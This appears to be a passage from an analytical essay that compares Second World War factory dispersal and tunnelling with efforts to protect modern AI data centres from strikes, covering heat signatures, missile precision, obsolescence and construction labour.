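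Messerschmitt could hide a wing shop under trees because the shop needed little cooling. A 200 MW site has to release its heat into the open air, and a forest would not hide the cooling equipment. Small sites are harder to spot. Epoch AI says it often misses those below 100 MW, so a state that split 200 MW across ten sites might conceal some of them, but it would need many more network links and crews.

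Most bombs in the Second World War missed their targets, so spreading workshops over a few miles gave real protection. A modern missile or drone can hit a particular building or the chillers beside it. Hendrycks and colleagues think no one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. A data centre has to be deeper or better hidden than a wartime German factory to be equally safe, so the time needed for mines and new tunnels is likely to be towards the long end of the estimates.

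A buried site might also be out of date by the time it opened. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice the size of today's largest. If a government started digging for 200 MW now and finished in five years, it would protect a small, ageing part of its computing power. Planners would have to dig for the size they expected to need, and larger halls would take longer.

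A data centre needs few people once it is running, so it would avoid the loss that hurt the Kharkov tank factory, most of whose workers never reached the Urals. But building one takes thousands of people. About 3,000 were on the site at Abilene in July 2025, many of them electricians and pipefitters whom other projects also wanted. A government that moved all its data centres at once would run short of these workers, much as Moscow's factories ran short of railway wagons in October 1941.

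The fastest tunnel conversion in the wartime record, the V-2 works, also depended on prisoners whom the SS worked to death. Modern machines can replace much of that labour, but a government that protected its builders would have to ventilate the tunnels, support the roofs and let people rest, most of which the German schedules left out.
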